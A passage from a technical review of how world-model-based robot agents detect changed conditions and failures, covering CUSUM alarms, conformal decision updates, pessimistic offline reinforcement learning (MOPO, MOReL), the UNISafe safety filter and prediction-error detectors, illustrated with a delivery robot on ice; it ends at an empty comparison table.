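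Another approach is to include some disturbed runs in the calibration. *SAFECAST* (2026) does so for robot policies that follow written instructions and reports better failure detection under changed conditions. However, the developers must choose the disturbances, so this approach again requires some advance knowledge of the anomalies.

### Adding up small deviations

A threshold on the peak score can miss a small change that persists. If the delivery robot's brakes wear down, each prediction may be only slightly wrong. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total:

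Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + sₜ)

The increment sₜ should be negative on average in normal conditions, so that the total W keeps falling back to zero. After a change, it should be positive on average. The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold h.

The best increment is the logarithm of the ratio of the observation's probability after the change to its probability before. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies this ratio to a self-driving car's errors in predicting how traffic will move. But calculating the ratio requires a description of the errors after the change, which an engineer rarely has.

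Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, need only data from normal conditions. Their increment is

sₜ = (eₜ − μ)² − σ² − c

where eₜ is the model's error, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that error in normal conditions, and c is a small allowance. Suppose σ is 1, c is 1 and worn brakes raise the average error by 1.5. A single error of that size is unremarkable. But the increment now averages 1.5² − 1 = 1.25, so with h = 25 the alarm comes after about 20 steps.

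The guarantee concerns the average time between false alarms. For an average of at least A steps, Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos set

h = 2C⁴ ln(A) / c

where C is a cap on the size of any one error. Because h depends on the logarithm of A, rare false alarms are fairly cheap. At ten predictions a second, A = 5,000 allows a false alarm every eight minutes or so, and a threshold 48% higher allows one every eight hours. The formula covers the worst case, though, and in the brake example it would give an h far above 25 and a correspondingly longer delay.

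The proofs also bound the average delay in detecting a change at roughly h divided by the average increment. This bound holds only if the change is large enough to make that increment positive, so the engineer has to decide how small a change the alarm should detect. The proofs assume that normal errors are independent of one another or satisfy a somewhat weaker condition, and that μ and σ² are known precisely. The procedure can also miss a change that makes errors smaller or steadier.

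CUSUM suits gradual changes better than sudden ones. When Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos simulated a flying target that abruptly changed its manoeuvre, the alarm sounded about 20 steps after the change on average. That delay would be two seconds for the delivery robot, which reaches the kerb in about three-quarters of a second if it starts braking on ice one metre away. An alarm on the peak score could react to the first large error, so it makes sense to run both alarms.

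Normal errors may also differ between activities. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives each driving mode its own CUSUM threshold. This method detects changes sooner than a single threshold does, with the same or a lower false-alarm rate.

### Thresholds that adjust during use

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold while the agent works. The simplest version raises the threshold after each prediction error that exceeds it and lowers it slightly after each one that doesn't. In the long run, errors exceed the threshold at the chosen rate, say 5%, however conditions change.

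This is useful for a planner that needs accurate safety margins, but it can stop an alarm from warning of a danger that persists. If the pavement stayed icy and the world model didn't learn, the threshold would rise until only 5% of errors exceeded it. The alarm would then rarely sound, even though the robot would still need 2.2 metres to stop. Feedback about actual failures makes this less likely. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) updates a robot's failure score after every episode based on the outcome, and combines the score with an adaptive threshold.

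Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust the agent's decisions directly. A number λ determines how boldly the agent acts, such as how much surprise the delivery robot tolerates before it slows down. After each decision the agent observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ)

where ε is the average loss the engineer accepts and η is the learning rate. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 lowers λ by 0.095, and each decision without loss raises it by 0.005. The robot therefore needs 19 good decisions to regain the boldness that one bad decision cost it.

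Lekeufack and colleagues prove that after t decisions (for t of at least K) the average loss is at most

ε + [(λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K] / t

The proof doesn't require exchangeability and holds even if an adversary chooses the events. It does require that the agent can observe its losses and that some setting, λ_safe, is cautious enough to bring the average loss down to ε within K steps. If λ starts 1 above λ_safe and K is 5, the bound in the example is 20% after 100 decisions and 6.5% after 1,000. The bound applies to the average loss over time, so it permits serious losses early on, and later good decisions can't make up for an irreversible one, such as a truck hitting the robot.

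Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy plaza among recorded pedestrians, with the update rule controlling how strongly it avoided them. At the three faster learning rates, the robot crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. At the slowest, it adapted too late and hit someone. With a planner that used adaptive conformal inference, the robot took 25 to 27 seconds and had collisions at every learning rate they tried. That planner widened its safety margins after any wrong prediction, even about a distant pedestrian. Sometimes this left no path, so the robot stood still and people walked into it.

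## Can planning keep an agent where its model is reliable?

An alarm interrupts an agent that already has a plan. A planner can also use the uncertainty signal earlier, while comparing imagined routes, to choose one that the world model predicts well.

### How a search finds the model's errors

Suppose the delivery robot compares 100 routes. Each is worth 10 points, but the world model's prediction for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. The planner picks the route with the highest prediction, which averages about 15 because the largest of 100 such errors is typically 2.5 standard deviations, or 5 points. The robot still gets 10. With 1,000 routes, the best prediction rises to about 16.5 and the robot still gets 10, so a more thorough search only widens the gap between prediction and result. Researchers call this model exploitation. A real model's errors also tend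 to be largest where data are sparse, so the search tends to lead the agent into unfamiliar places.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) saw this in *MOReL* when they trained simulated walking robots inside a learned model without any safeguard. For three of the four robots, performance in the true simulator could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement.

The problem is sharpest in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset. An agent that can still practise will try the overrated route, see it fail and correct its model, but an offline agent can't. It could stay close to the recorded behavior, but Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) argue in *MOPO* that recordings are usually far from optimal and may come from a different task. They took recordings of a simulated robot learning to run and used them to train a policy that also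 jumps as high as possible. The best recorded run scored 1,809 on the new task. The best method that keeps close to the recorded actions scored 1,070, and their own method, MOPO, scored 4,017.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

MOPO trains a policy inside the learned model, but with a reduced reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward, u is an estimate of the model's error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that if u is large enough, a policy's return in the penalized model is a lower bound on its real return.

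1. At each imagined step, the model predicts a slightly wrong distribution of next states. The error in the predicted return is the discounted sum of the resulting errors in the value of the next state.
2. Each of those errors is at most c times the distance between the predicted and the true distribution. If no reward exceeds r_max in size and the discount factor is γ (a reward one step later counts γ times as much), then c = r_max / (1 − γ), the highest possible return.
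3. Suppose u(s, a) is at least as large as that distance for every state and action. With λ = γc, the penalty then removes at least as much return as the model could have added by mistake.

The theorem also limits how much the penalty can cost. Let ε(π) be the total discounted uncertainty that a policy π meets inside the model. The policy π̂ that MOPO finds then satisfies, for every other policy π,

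real return of π̂ ≥ real return of π − 2λε(π)

The factor of 2 is there because the model may underestimate π's return by up to λε(π), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. The policy that collected the data mostly visits states where the model is accurate, so ε is small for that policy, and MOPO should do at least about as well.

The prescribed penalty is very large. If γ is 0.99 and rewards go up to 1, λ is 99, so a model error of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99, nearly the maximum for a step. Yu and colleagues therefore let the developer tune λ.

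The more serious difficulty is the premise that u is never smaller than the true error. An ensemble can't guarantee this, because its members can all make the same mistake. If the delivery robot's five models did so on black ice, their disagreement would be close to zero, and the penalized return would no longer be a lower bound. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their own estimator has no guarantee either. It uses the largest spread that any one network predicts, rather than the disagreement between networks.

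### The weight at which the choice flips

In the earlier example, the salted street had a predicted return of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, and the short cut across the snow had 12 and 4. The planner's scores are therefore 10 − λ and 12 − 4λ, which are equal when

λ = (12 − 10) / (4 − 1) = 2/3

The robot can also stay at the depot, which earns nothing and involves no uncertainty.

| Penalty weight λ | Salted street | Short cut | Depot | Choice |
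|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 | Short cut |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 0 | Short cut |
| 2/3 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 0 | Tie between the routes |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 | Salted street |
| 12 | −2 | −36 | 0 | Depot |

*Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) describes a similar penalty at its two extreme weights. With a weight of zero, the agent just plans with its learned model, and with an infinite weight, it ignores the reward and only tries to stay near its data.

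A larger weight can't make up for a missing signal. If the ensemble estimated the short cut's uncertainty at 1.5, the robot would switch to the street only at λ = 4. If it estimated the uncertainty at 1, the same as the street's, the short cut would score higher than the street at every weight, and raising λ would change nothing until the penalty was large enough to keep the robot at the depot. Penalizing uncertainty could even cause more collisions if the unfamiliar route were the safe one.

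### Ending the imagined run

A large enough reward can also outweigh the penalty. If an urgent parcel raised the short cut's return to 40, the robot would cross the snow at any penalty weight below 10. Kidambi and colleagues' method, MOReL, prevents this by cutting the imagined run short. When the predictions of any two models in its ensemble differ by more than a threshold, the run moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step.

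The delivery robot's five speed predictions differed by at most 0.04 metres per second on dry pavement and by 0.70 on snow. With a disagreement threshold of 0.2, a simulated rollout along the short cut ends at the first snowy step, so it never reaches the parcel reward, however large that reward is. Yu and colleagues suggest that their softer penalty may have an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

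MOReL has its own theorem. If the model's error is at most α wherever the method treats the model as reliable, a policy's value in the pessimistic model can exceed its real value by at most

2γR_max α / (1 − γ)²

plus a term for errors in the starting state. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, this comes to 19,800α. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so the bound is empty once α exceeds about 1%. The premise is also as hard to satisfy as MOPO's, since the working version of MOReL relies on a hand-tuned disagreement threshold and not on a known α.

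Pessimism reduces return most when the best policy soon has to enter an unknown region. If that policy first gets there at step T, the corresponding term in the bound on lost return is 2R_max γᵀ / (1 − γ). In the same example, this is about 1 point for T = 500 but 121 points for T = 50. Kidambi and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method that learns only from the dataset can do much better.

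In the MOReL experiments, the return in the pessimistic model never rose far above the true return. On D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats MOReL's early ending and MOPO's penalty as parts that a developer can combine.

### Which penalties track real errors

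Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such penalties are high where a model is wrong. They trained policies in learned models with no penalty and kept the five whose returns the models overestimated most. They then replayed each imagined step in the true simulator to measure the model's error. For comparison, they repeated the measurement on recordings of other policies that had not been optimized against the model. The table gives the rank correlation between penalty and error (1 is a perfect ranking) for two simulated robots.

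| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two models (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
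| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation, which combines predicted noise with disagreement, did best by a small margin. For HalfCheetah, every penalty was less accurate on the steps an exploiting policy had steered toward, which are where a planner most needs the penalty. MOPO's penalty did surprisingly well for a measure of noise. One likely reason is that these simulators have no randomness, so a wide predicted spread can only reflect the network's own errors. I wouldn't expect it to do as well where there is real randomness, such as on a street full of pedestrians.

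The penalties were better at detecting model errors than at detecting unfamiliar states. The ensemble standard deviation ranked a step from the tenth with the largest model errors above an ordinary step about 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a step from the tenth farthest from the data. Lu and colleagues suggest this may help explain why methods that use these penalties succeed, because a model can be accurate far from its data and a policy can then use its predictions there.

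They also found that the original settings were poor. Yu and colleagues had tried only 1 and 5 for the penalty weight and for the number of steps in a rollout. An automatic search often selected much larger values, up to 39 for the weight and 47 for the steps, and raised the average D4RL score from 34 to 65. With one setting for all tasks, the average was 49. Errors in imagined rollouts came in spikes and didn't always build up, so a rollout could recover from a spike if the penalty was high at that moment. But this search has to try out many policies, and a developer with only a fixed dataset may have no safe way to do that.

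### A perfect model can make training fail

Offline model-based methods can fail even with a perfect model. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the true simulator and changed nothing else. Every uncertainty penalty then becomes zero, so methods that differ only in their penalty become identical. On five of nine datasets, the resulting method scored at least 84% lower than a leading penalized method using a learned model. On one of them, it scored 6, compared with 113 for the penalized method.

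The cause lies in how these methods learn from short rollouts. They train a value network Q, which estimates the return from a state and action onwards, with the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. Suppose every imagined run starts at a recorded position and lasts five steps, and the delivery robot needs all five to reach a certain courtyard. The courtyard appears only at the end of a run. Training uses its estimated value to update the step before it, but never updates the courtyard's own value. If the network happens to rate the courtyard highly, nothing corrects the estimate, and the policy heads there.

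Sims and colleagues call such places edge-of-reach states. In a small test world, they corrected the values of only these states, 0.4% of the states in training, and the failure disappeared. As a practical remedy, they train several value networks and use the lowest estimate, since the networks give different estimates for states whose values they have never updated. With the perfect model, this method scored at least 76 on all nine datasets.

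Sims and colleagues argue that earlier penalties worked because model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so the penalties kept policies away from these states by accident. This makes the benchmark results weaker evidence that a penalty protects an agent from its model's errors. They caution that models of these benchmark tasks are already very accurate, and that in other environments model errors and the edge-of-reach problem may occur together. A planner that scores its rollouts without a learned value at the end shouldn't have the edge-of-reach problem, though it can still exploit errors in its model.

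### Counting the unknown as a failure

MOPO and MOReL build caution into the policy that does the task. Seo and colleagues instead train a separate safety filter, UNISafe, which can check the actions of any policy or human operator. Their world model is a version of DreamerV3, trained on recordings in which each moment is labeled as failure or no failure.

A classifier first gives each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state looks like a labelled failure. UNISafe then adds the uncertainty u of the latest step to the latent state and calculates a combined margin:

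m(z, u) = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

Here ε is the calibrated uncertainty threshold and κ is a positive scaling constant. The combined margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the model's uncertainty about how the agent would get there exceeds ε.

A negative margin alone would often come too late, because a robot one step from the snow may be moving too fast to stop. UNISafe therefore uses reachability analysis, a method from control theory that works out from which states an agent can still avoid failure. It learns a safety value V that satisfies, apart from a discount factor close to 1,

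V(now) = min{m(now), max over actions of V(next)}

V is the worst margin the agent will meet if it does its best from now on. Suppose the margins on the delivery robot's best path are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Then V is 0.3 and the robot is safe. If it drives at full speed for another second, every path may cross the snow, and the margins on the best one may be 0.7, 0.4 and −0.2. V is then −0.2, although the robot is still on dry pavement. Because the formula takes a minimum and not a sum, no later reward can make up for the snow.

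Seo and colleagues use only imagined rollouts to learn V and a fallback policy that maximizes it. At run time, the robot's usual policy proposes an action. The filter allows the action if the predicted next state has a high enough V, and otherwise substitutes the fallback's action. If the model's uncertainty about the fallback's action is also too high, the robot should halt and request human help.

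Seo and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 safe expert runs and only 50 random ones, some of which hit the obstacle. From 181 difficult starting positions, the fallback policy kept the car safe in 82% of runs, compared with 63% for a filter that used only the labelled failures. With 500 random runs in the data, the two filters classified states equally accurately (97%), so uncertainty helped mainly where examples of failure were scarce. Leaving the mapped area was safe but unfamiliar, so they used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. A real robot would not have that information, which makes the result less general.

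### Block stacks and a real tower

In the harder simulation, a robot arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Seo and colleagues ran the same task policy from 1,000 random starting conditions with each filter. An attempt counts as unfinished if time runs out before it succeeds or fails.

| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
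| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and high epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and high total variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The epistemic measure is the Jensen–Rényi divergence, and the total variance is the variance of the models' mean predictions.

Compared with no filter, the epistemic version cut failures by 21 percentage points, while successes rose by 14 points and unfinished attempts by 7. The total-variance version cut failures by 23 points, but it also lowered the success rate and raised unfinished attempts by 27 points. With 1,000 attempts each, the difference between their failure rates, 20% and 18%, could be due to chance. The choice between them therefore depends on how harmful an unfinished task is.

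When the blocks varied in size, weight and friction, the filter also cut the same policy's failure rate from 52% to 22%. With a filter that avoided only known failures, the rate was 49%.

Seo and colleagues also compared the filter with a soft penalty in the style of MOPO. They trained a new policy on the recorded data, subtracting half the epistemic uncertainty from its reward. It failed in 63% of attempts on the ordinary blocks and 95% on the varied ones. Adding the filter reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. The penalty helped, since a policy trained without it did nothing useful, but it was not enough to make the robot safe. They report only one penalty weight, and a larger one might have done better.

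The test on a real robot used the game Jenga, in which a player removes a block from a tower and places it on top. The training data were 720 recordings from a robot arm with two cameras: 480 successes, 90 collapses and 150 random movements that never touched the tower. Seo and colleagues then replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had fallen. The tower fell in 8% of the replays when UNISafe corrected the commands, compared with 82% when they used a filter that avoided only known failures, even though they had set that filter to intervene sooner.

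This is a large difference on real hardware, but replayed commands don't respond to what the filter does, so the test measures whether the filter prevents a collapse and doesn't show whether the robot can still finish its task. When a person operated the arm with the filter on, they could tilt and extract blocks freely, and the filter intervened when erratic movements put the tower at risk.

UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state, and that no unknown disturbance or visual distraction appears while it is running. The delivery robot would meet the first condition if it left a dry depot, but not if someone switched it on in a frozen car park. A slippery patch that looks like ordinary ground would break the second condition, and Cao and Bansal's ensemble failed to notice a patch like this. Halting offers some protection. In the Jenga set-up, the system kept working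 when the target block changed color, but halted when the scene looked very different from the training data.

Seo and colleagues stress that their calibration guarantee doesn't cover the whole filter, which also depends on a learned safety value and on a world model that can be wrong even in familiar situations. The safety value averages over random outcomes instead of using the worst one. If a pedestrian steps into the robot's path once in a hundred times, the average may look safe even though the robot can't avoid that one collision.

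## How well does prediction error detect changed conditions?

The planners and filters in the previous section rely on uncertainty that the model estimates in advance. This estimate can stay low after conditions change, as it did in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. To test whether prediction error detects such changes better, researchers alter a simulation or a robot after training, or collect runs that went wrong, and check whether and when the error triggers an alarm.

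### Changing the rules of a simulation

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the widest range of changes. They trained agents with DreamerV2 world models in a grid world with doors and keys (MiniGrid), four Atari games, and the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies balance, stand and walk. They then altered the environments' appearance or physics, for example by preventing doors from opening, making cars invisible or lengthening limbs.

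Their detector, which needs no tuned threshold, compares four estimates of the same latent state. The full estimate uses the model's memory and the new image. The others use only the memory, only the image, or neither. If D(x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the full estimate from estimate x, a step counts as normal when

D(memory) ≤ D(neither) − D(image)

The left side is the Bayesian surprise. The right side measures how much better the image alone is than no information. In a familiar environment, a trained model's memory predicts most of what the image will show, so the left side is small. After a change, the memory predicts the wrong thing and the left side rises sharply. The right side can also shrink, because the model may interpret the new image poorly.

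Suppose one latent number tracks the delivery robot's speed, every estimate has a spread of 0.1, and the model guesses 1.00 metres per second when it has no information. (The figures are invented.)

| Situation | Full estimate | Memory only | Image only | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry pavement | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 11.2 | Normal |
| Ice | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 24.5 | 1.5 | Alarm |

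The alarm in this example would be too sensitive if the robot were driving normally at exactly 1.00 metres per second, because D(neither) would be zero and almost any surprise would set it off. A real latent state contains many numbers, which are unlikely to all match the default guess at once. Still, Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality is an approximation and can fail when nothing has changed.

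They compared it with RIQN, a 2021 detector that predicts each observation with an ensemble of five models and adds up the errors with CUSUM. They tuned RIQN for each environment. The table shows the average detection delay, in steps, from when the change became observable, and the AUC, which is the probability that a detector scores a changed step higher than a normal one (0.5 is chance).

| Change | Delay, inequality | Delay, RIQN | AUC, inequality | AUC, RIQN |
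|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: agent jumps to a random place | 0 | 6 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Freeway: cars become invisible | 0 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 53 | 348 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Seaquest: gravity gets stronger | 46 | 157 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Cart-pole: heavier pole | 52 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Walker: much more friction | 6 | 14 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Quadruped: much stiffer joints | 113 | 103 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

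The inequality detected changes in appearance almost at once, but it often took dozens of steps to detect changes in physics. It scored no better than chance at detecting the quadruped's stiffer joints. Ice mainly changes the physics, so it could also take dozens of steps to detect. At ten predictions a second, a delay of 50 steps would be five seconds.

RIQN detected the change faster in 12 of the 24 DeepMind Control tests, but a detector that flags most normal steps will also flag a changed one quickly. RIQN's false-alarm rate in these tests averaged 28% and reached 68% on the cart-pole, compared with at most 1% for the inequality.

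Some alarms came from gaps in the agent's experience, not from a change in the environment. One agent had always crossed the map from left to right, so the detector flagged the back of a door, which the agent had never seen. When Zollicoffer and colleagues trained the agent from both sides, accuracy in that test rose from 49% to 91%. They also tested the policy's own uncertainty as the signal, but it was only weakly related to the world model's surprise.

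### Raw errors and a broomstick

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, propose an emergency stop that triggers when observations diverge from a world model's predictions. At each step, a DreamerV3 model predicts the next 16 observations. After those 16 steps, the program averages the absolute errors. Domberg and Schildbach recorded these errors in their experiments but did not run the emergency stop or measure detection and false-alarm rates.

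When Domberg and Schildbach raised gravity by 50%, a simulated walker kept falling, and the prediction error rose with each fall. In another test, they tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow to imitate a broken actuator, and the error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. But it had already peaked at about 1.5 while the healthy arm was picking up a ball, so a fixed threshold high enough to ignore that normal movement would have missed the fault. The error for the elbow's speed showed the fault much more clearly than the average error across all variables, and some changes were indistinguishable from noise in that average. Domberg and Schildbach therefore suggest monitoring individual variables or small groups.

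In the real-world test, the researchers hit a 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick as it flew around a square. The prediction error peaked clearly at the blow and then returned to its earlier level, although it fluctuated more throughout the flight than in simulation. This shows that the signal can be detected despite real sensor noise, but one blow isn't enough to estimate how often an alarm would work.

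Averaging over 16 steps also delays the signal. At ten steps a second, the delivery robot would wait 1.6 seconds for the full average, but on ice it reaches the kerb in about half that time. A shorter window would give an earlier signal but might make small changes harder to detect.

### Training only on normal runs

Ward and colleagues trained a world model with only 570,000 parameters on normal runs. The model takes images compressed by an existing NVIDIA encoder and predicts the next latent state along with a standard deviation. They tested two alarm scores, the average predicted standard deviation and the prediction error.

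In the simulated Push-T task, an agent pushes a blue T-shaped block into a matching slot. The researchers recolored the block orange or green, halved its friction, or removed the friction entirely, and ran each version 512 times. The model's uncertainty was generally higher than in normal runs under all four changes, but the paper shows this in histograms and gives no detection rates. The low-friction block looks the same as the normal one in a still image, so the higher uncertainty presumably came from its unusual movement over several steps, which is encouraging for detecting hazards like ice.

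The cable-handling test used real robots that a technician steered remotely. The failures were mostly dropped cables, so this test concerned mistakes rather than changed surroundings. With thresholds meant to allow 15% false alarms, the uncertainty score detected 95% of failures and prediction error 88%, and each flagged about 12% of normal runs. A density model with far more parameters detected 91%. But the test included only nine failed runs and seven normal ones. Each failed run accounts for 11 percentage points of the detection rate, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

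Huang and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 320 failed and 80 successful runs of surgical tasks. The 20 types of failure included slipping needles, blood on the lens and a frozen camera. Their generative world model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a prediction of the latent state four steps ahead, given recent images and the robot's commands. To score an outcome, they run this process backwards from the observed state and measure the result's squared distance from zero. A normal outcome leads back to ordinary noise, close to zero, while an abnormal one usually ends up much farther away.

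All the scores in the next table come from the same runs. They also use the same world model, except for the score without commands and the last two scores.

| Score, wrist camera | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backward score | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Model's uncertainty | 4.1% | 0% |
| Backward score, model without the robot's commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
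| Density of the current observation | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Random network distillation | 42.2% | 2.5% |

Plain prediction error did badly, probably because it compares the outcome with a single prediction and so penalizes normal variation. The backward score accounts for the whole range of outcomes that are normal under the model.

Uncertainty did worst here, although it had been the best score in the cable test. Ward and colleagues' model outputs uncertainty directly as a standard deviation, while Huang and colleagues measured it as the spread of 16 sampled predictions. They argue that uncertainty measures how confident the forecast is, not whether the outcome fits it. If a needle slips after a confident forecast, the uncertainty can stay low.

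The camera's position affected detection as much as the choice of score did. With a fixed camera, the backward score detected only 46.2% of failures and missed all 20 insecure needle grasps. With the wrist camera, it missed 2 of the 20. Deliberately induced failures were also easier to detect than the policy's own failures (98.7% versus 87.8% with the wrist camera), so tests that rely on injected faults may overstate how well a detector works in use.

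### Do examples of failure help?

A developer who has recordings of failures can train a detector to recognize them. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this using only labels for whether each whole run succeeded. Before each batch of actions, a version of V-JEPA 2 predicts the resulting latent state. A small transformer converts the sequence of predictions into a failure score. The method uses the world model's predictions as a description of what the robot is doing and never calculates a prediction error.

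Foresight was compared with three detectors that learn only from successful runs. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The AUC here measures how well a detector ranks whole runs, with failures above successes.

| Simulated tasks | Average steps | Balanced accuracy, Foresight | Balanced accuracy, best without failures | AUC, Foresight | AUC, best without failures |
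|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

On the two shorter sets of tasks, Foresight ranked runs about as well as the best detector trained without failures. Its advantage was clear only on the long household tasks of BEHAVIOR-1K, such as cooking hot dogs. This advantage depends on following how a run develops, not on labels alone. A version of Foresight that used the same labels but judged each step separately reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.56 on these tasks.

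A detector trained on one policy's failures may not work for another policy. In tests on a real robot arm, a detector trained on a policy called π0.5 had an AUC of 0.94 on a policy called ACT, but one trained on ACT had an AUC of only 0.56 on π0.5, close to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes. If it misses a toy lion, it may pick up a banana and then go back for the lion. A detector trained only on ACT might classify the recovery as a failure.

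Labelled failures therefore seem most useful for long tasks with a fixed policy. For a surgical robot, or for a hazard nobody has recorded yet, a detector that learns from normal runs may be the only option.

### Late alarms and slow failures

Even a correct alarm can come too late. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the alarm from the wrist camera came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was 0.07 seconds for blood on the lens and 0.44 seconds for a dropped needle, but 3.44 seconds when an object started in an unfamiliar position. A surgeon might have time to correct the misplaced object, but a dropped needle has already left the gripper when the alarm sounds.

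*PREFAIL* (2026), a study of robots that lift and place objects, scores alarms against this deadline. It defines the last moment when an intervention can still work and counts a correct alarm after that moment as an error. Most evaluations are less strict. *RESCUE* (2026) notes that earlier work mainly measures how reliably and how early monitors identify failures. *RESCUE* instead examines whether an alarm is worth acting on, since an intervention also changes the physical scene.

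Other failures may produce no prediction error at all. A delivery robot waiting at a locked gate correctly predicts that the next image will show a locked gate. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), getting stuck or making no progress accounted for 24.5% and 30.2% of failures in two simulated tests, and 12.2% on a real robot.

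Gradual drift can similarly go undetected, because many detectors start each prediction from the latest observation. *CheckVLA* (2026) does this to keep errors from building up over the rollout. But if the robot is already slightly off course, the next prediction starts from the wrong position and may still be accurate, producing little error. Huang and colleagues note that their score may also weaken once the recent history is abnormal.

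CUSUM can add up small errors, but it doesn't help if the errors are no larger than usual, and a stuck robot's errors may be smaller than usual. The robot therefore also needs a check on progress, which could be just a time limit for each stage of the task. Foresight can partly learn to check progress from its labels. An object on the table is normal before a grasp but a sign of failure after the robot has tried to lift it, and a detector that follows the sequence of actions can distinguish the two cases.

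### Ignoring a faulty sensor

Sometimes a sensor is wrong but the world has not changed. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026) use surprise to decide which readings to ignore so that the agent can carry on, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*. When surprise is abnormally high, the agent searches for the combination of sensors with the lowest Bayesian surprise and acts only on those. A missing sensor would itself be surprising, so they switch sensors off at random during training.

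In a test in the driving simulator CARLA, faults such as noise, glare and blocked views corrupted up to five of the agent's sensors. The agent identified the failed sensors and still earned high rewards. The test was favorable because at least one sensor always stayed clean. Several sensors were also bird's-eye views, some of which showed the surrounding vehicles directly, so one clean sensor could provide much of what the agent needed.

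When an agent has only one camera, it can't switch to another sensor. Its world model tries to reconstruct each image without using its memory, and the agent rejects the image if the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations from the normal average. The agent then tries a cleaned-up version of the image. If it rejects that version too, it acts on the latent state its world model predicts instead of the image. These predictions gradually drift from reality, so the agent resets its memory when it next accepts a clean image.

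On a four-lane road in CARLA, this method scored highest under every type of corruption. Corrupting more of the images did more harm than corrupting each one more heavily, as one would expect if the main danger is going a long time without a usable image. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues suggest that an agent could use its predicted state to take a conservative action, such as pulling over.

Rejecting surprising data is risky if the world has changed. If the delivery robot's wheels lock on ice, its wheel sensor indicates that it has almost stopped, as the model predicted, while its camera shows it sliding towards the kerb. The combination of sensors with the lowest surprise might be the wheel sensor alone, so the robot would ignore the camera. An engineer could reduce this risk by having the robot slow down whenever its sensors disagree, before it chooses which one to use.

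### Which results can be compared

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, groups the detectors from Ward's, Huang's and Zhang's teams together as checks that run while a robot acts. Most of the numbers reported for these detectors measure different things, so they don't support a reliable ranking.

| Study | What the test contained | Detection | False alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
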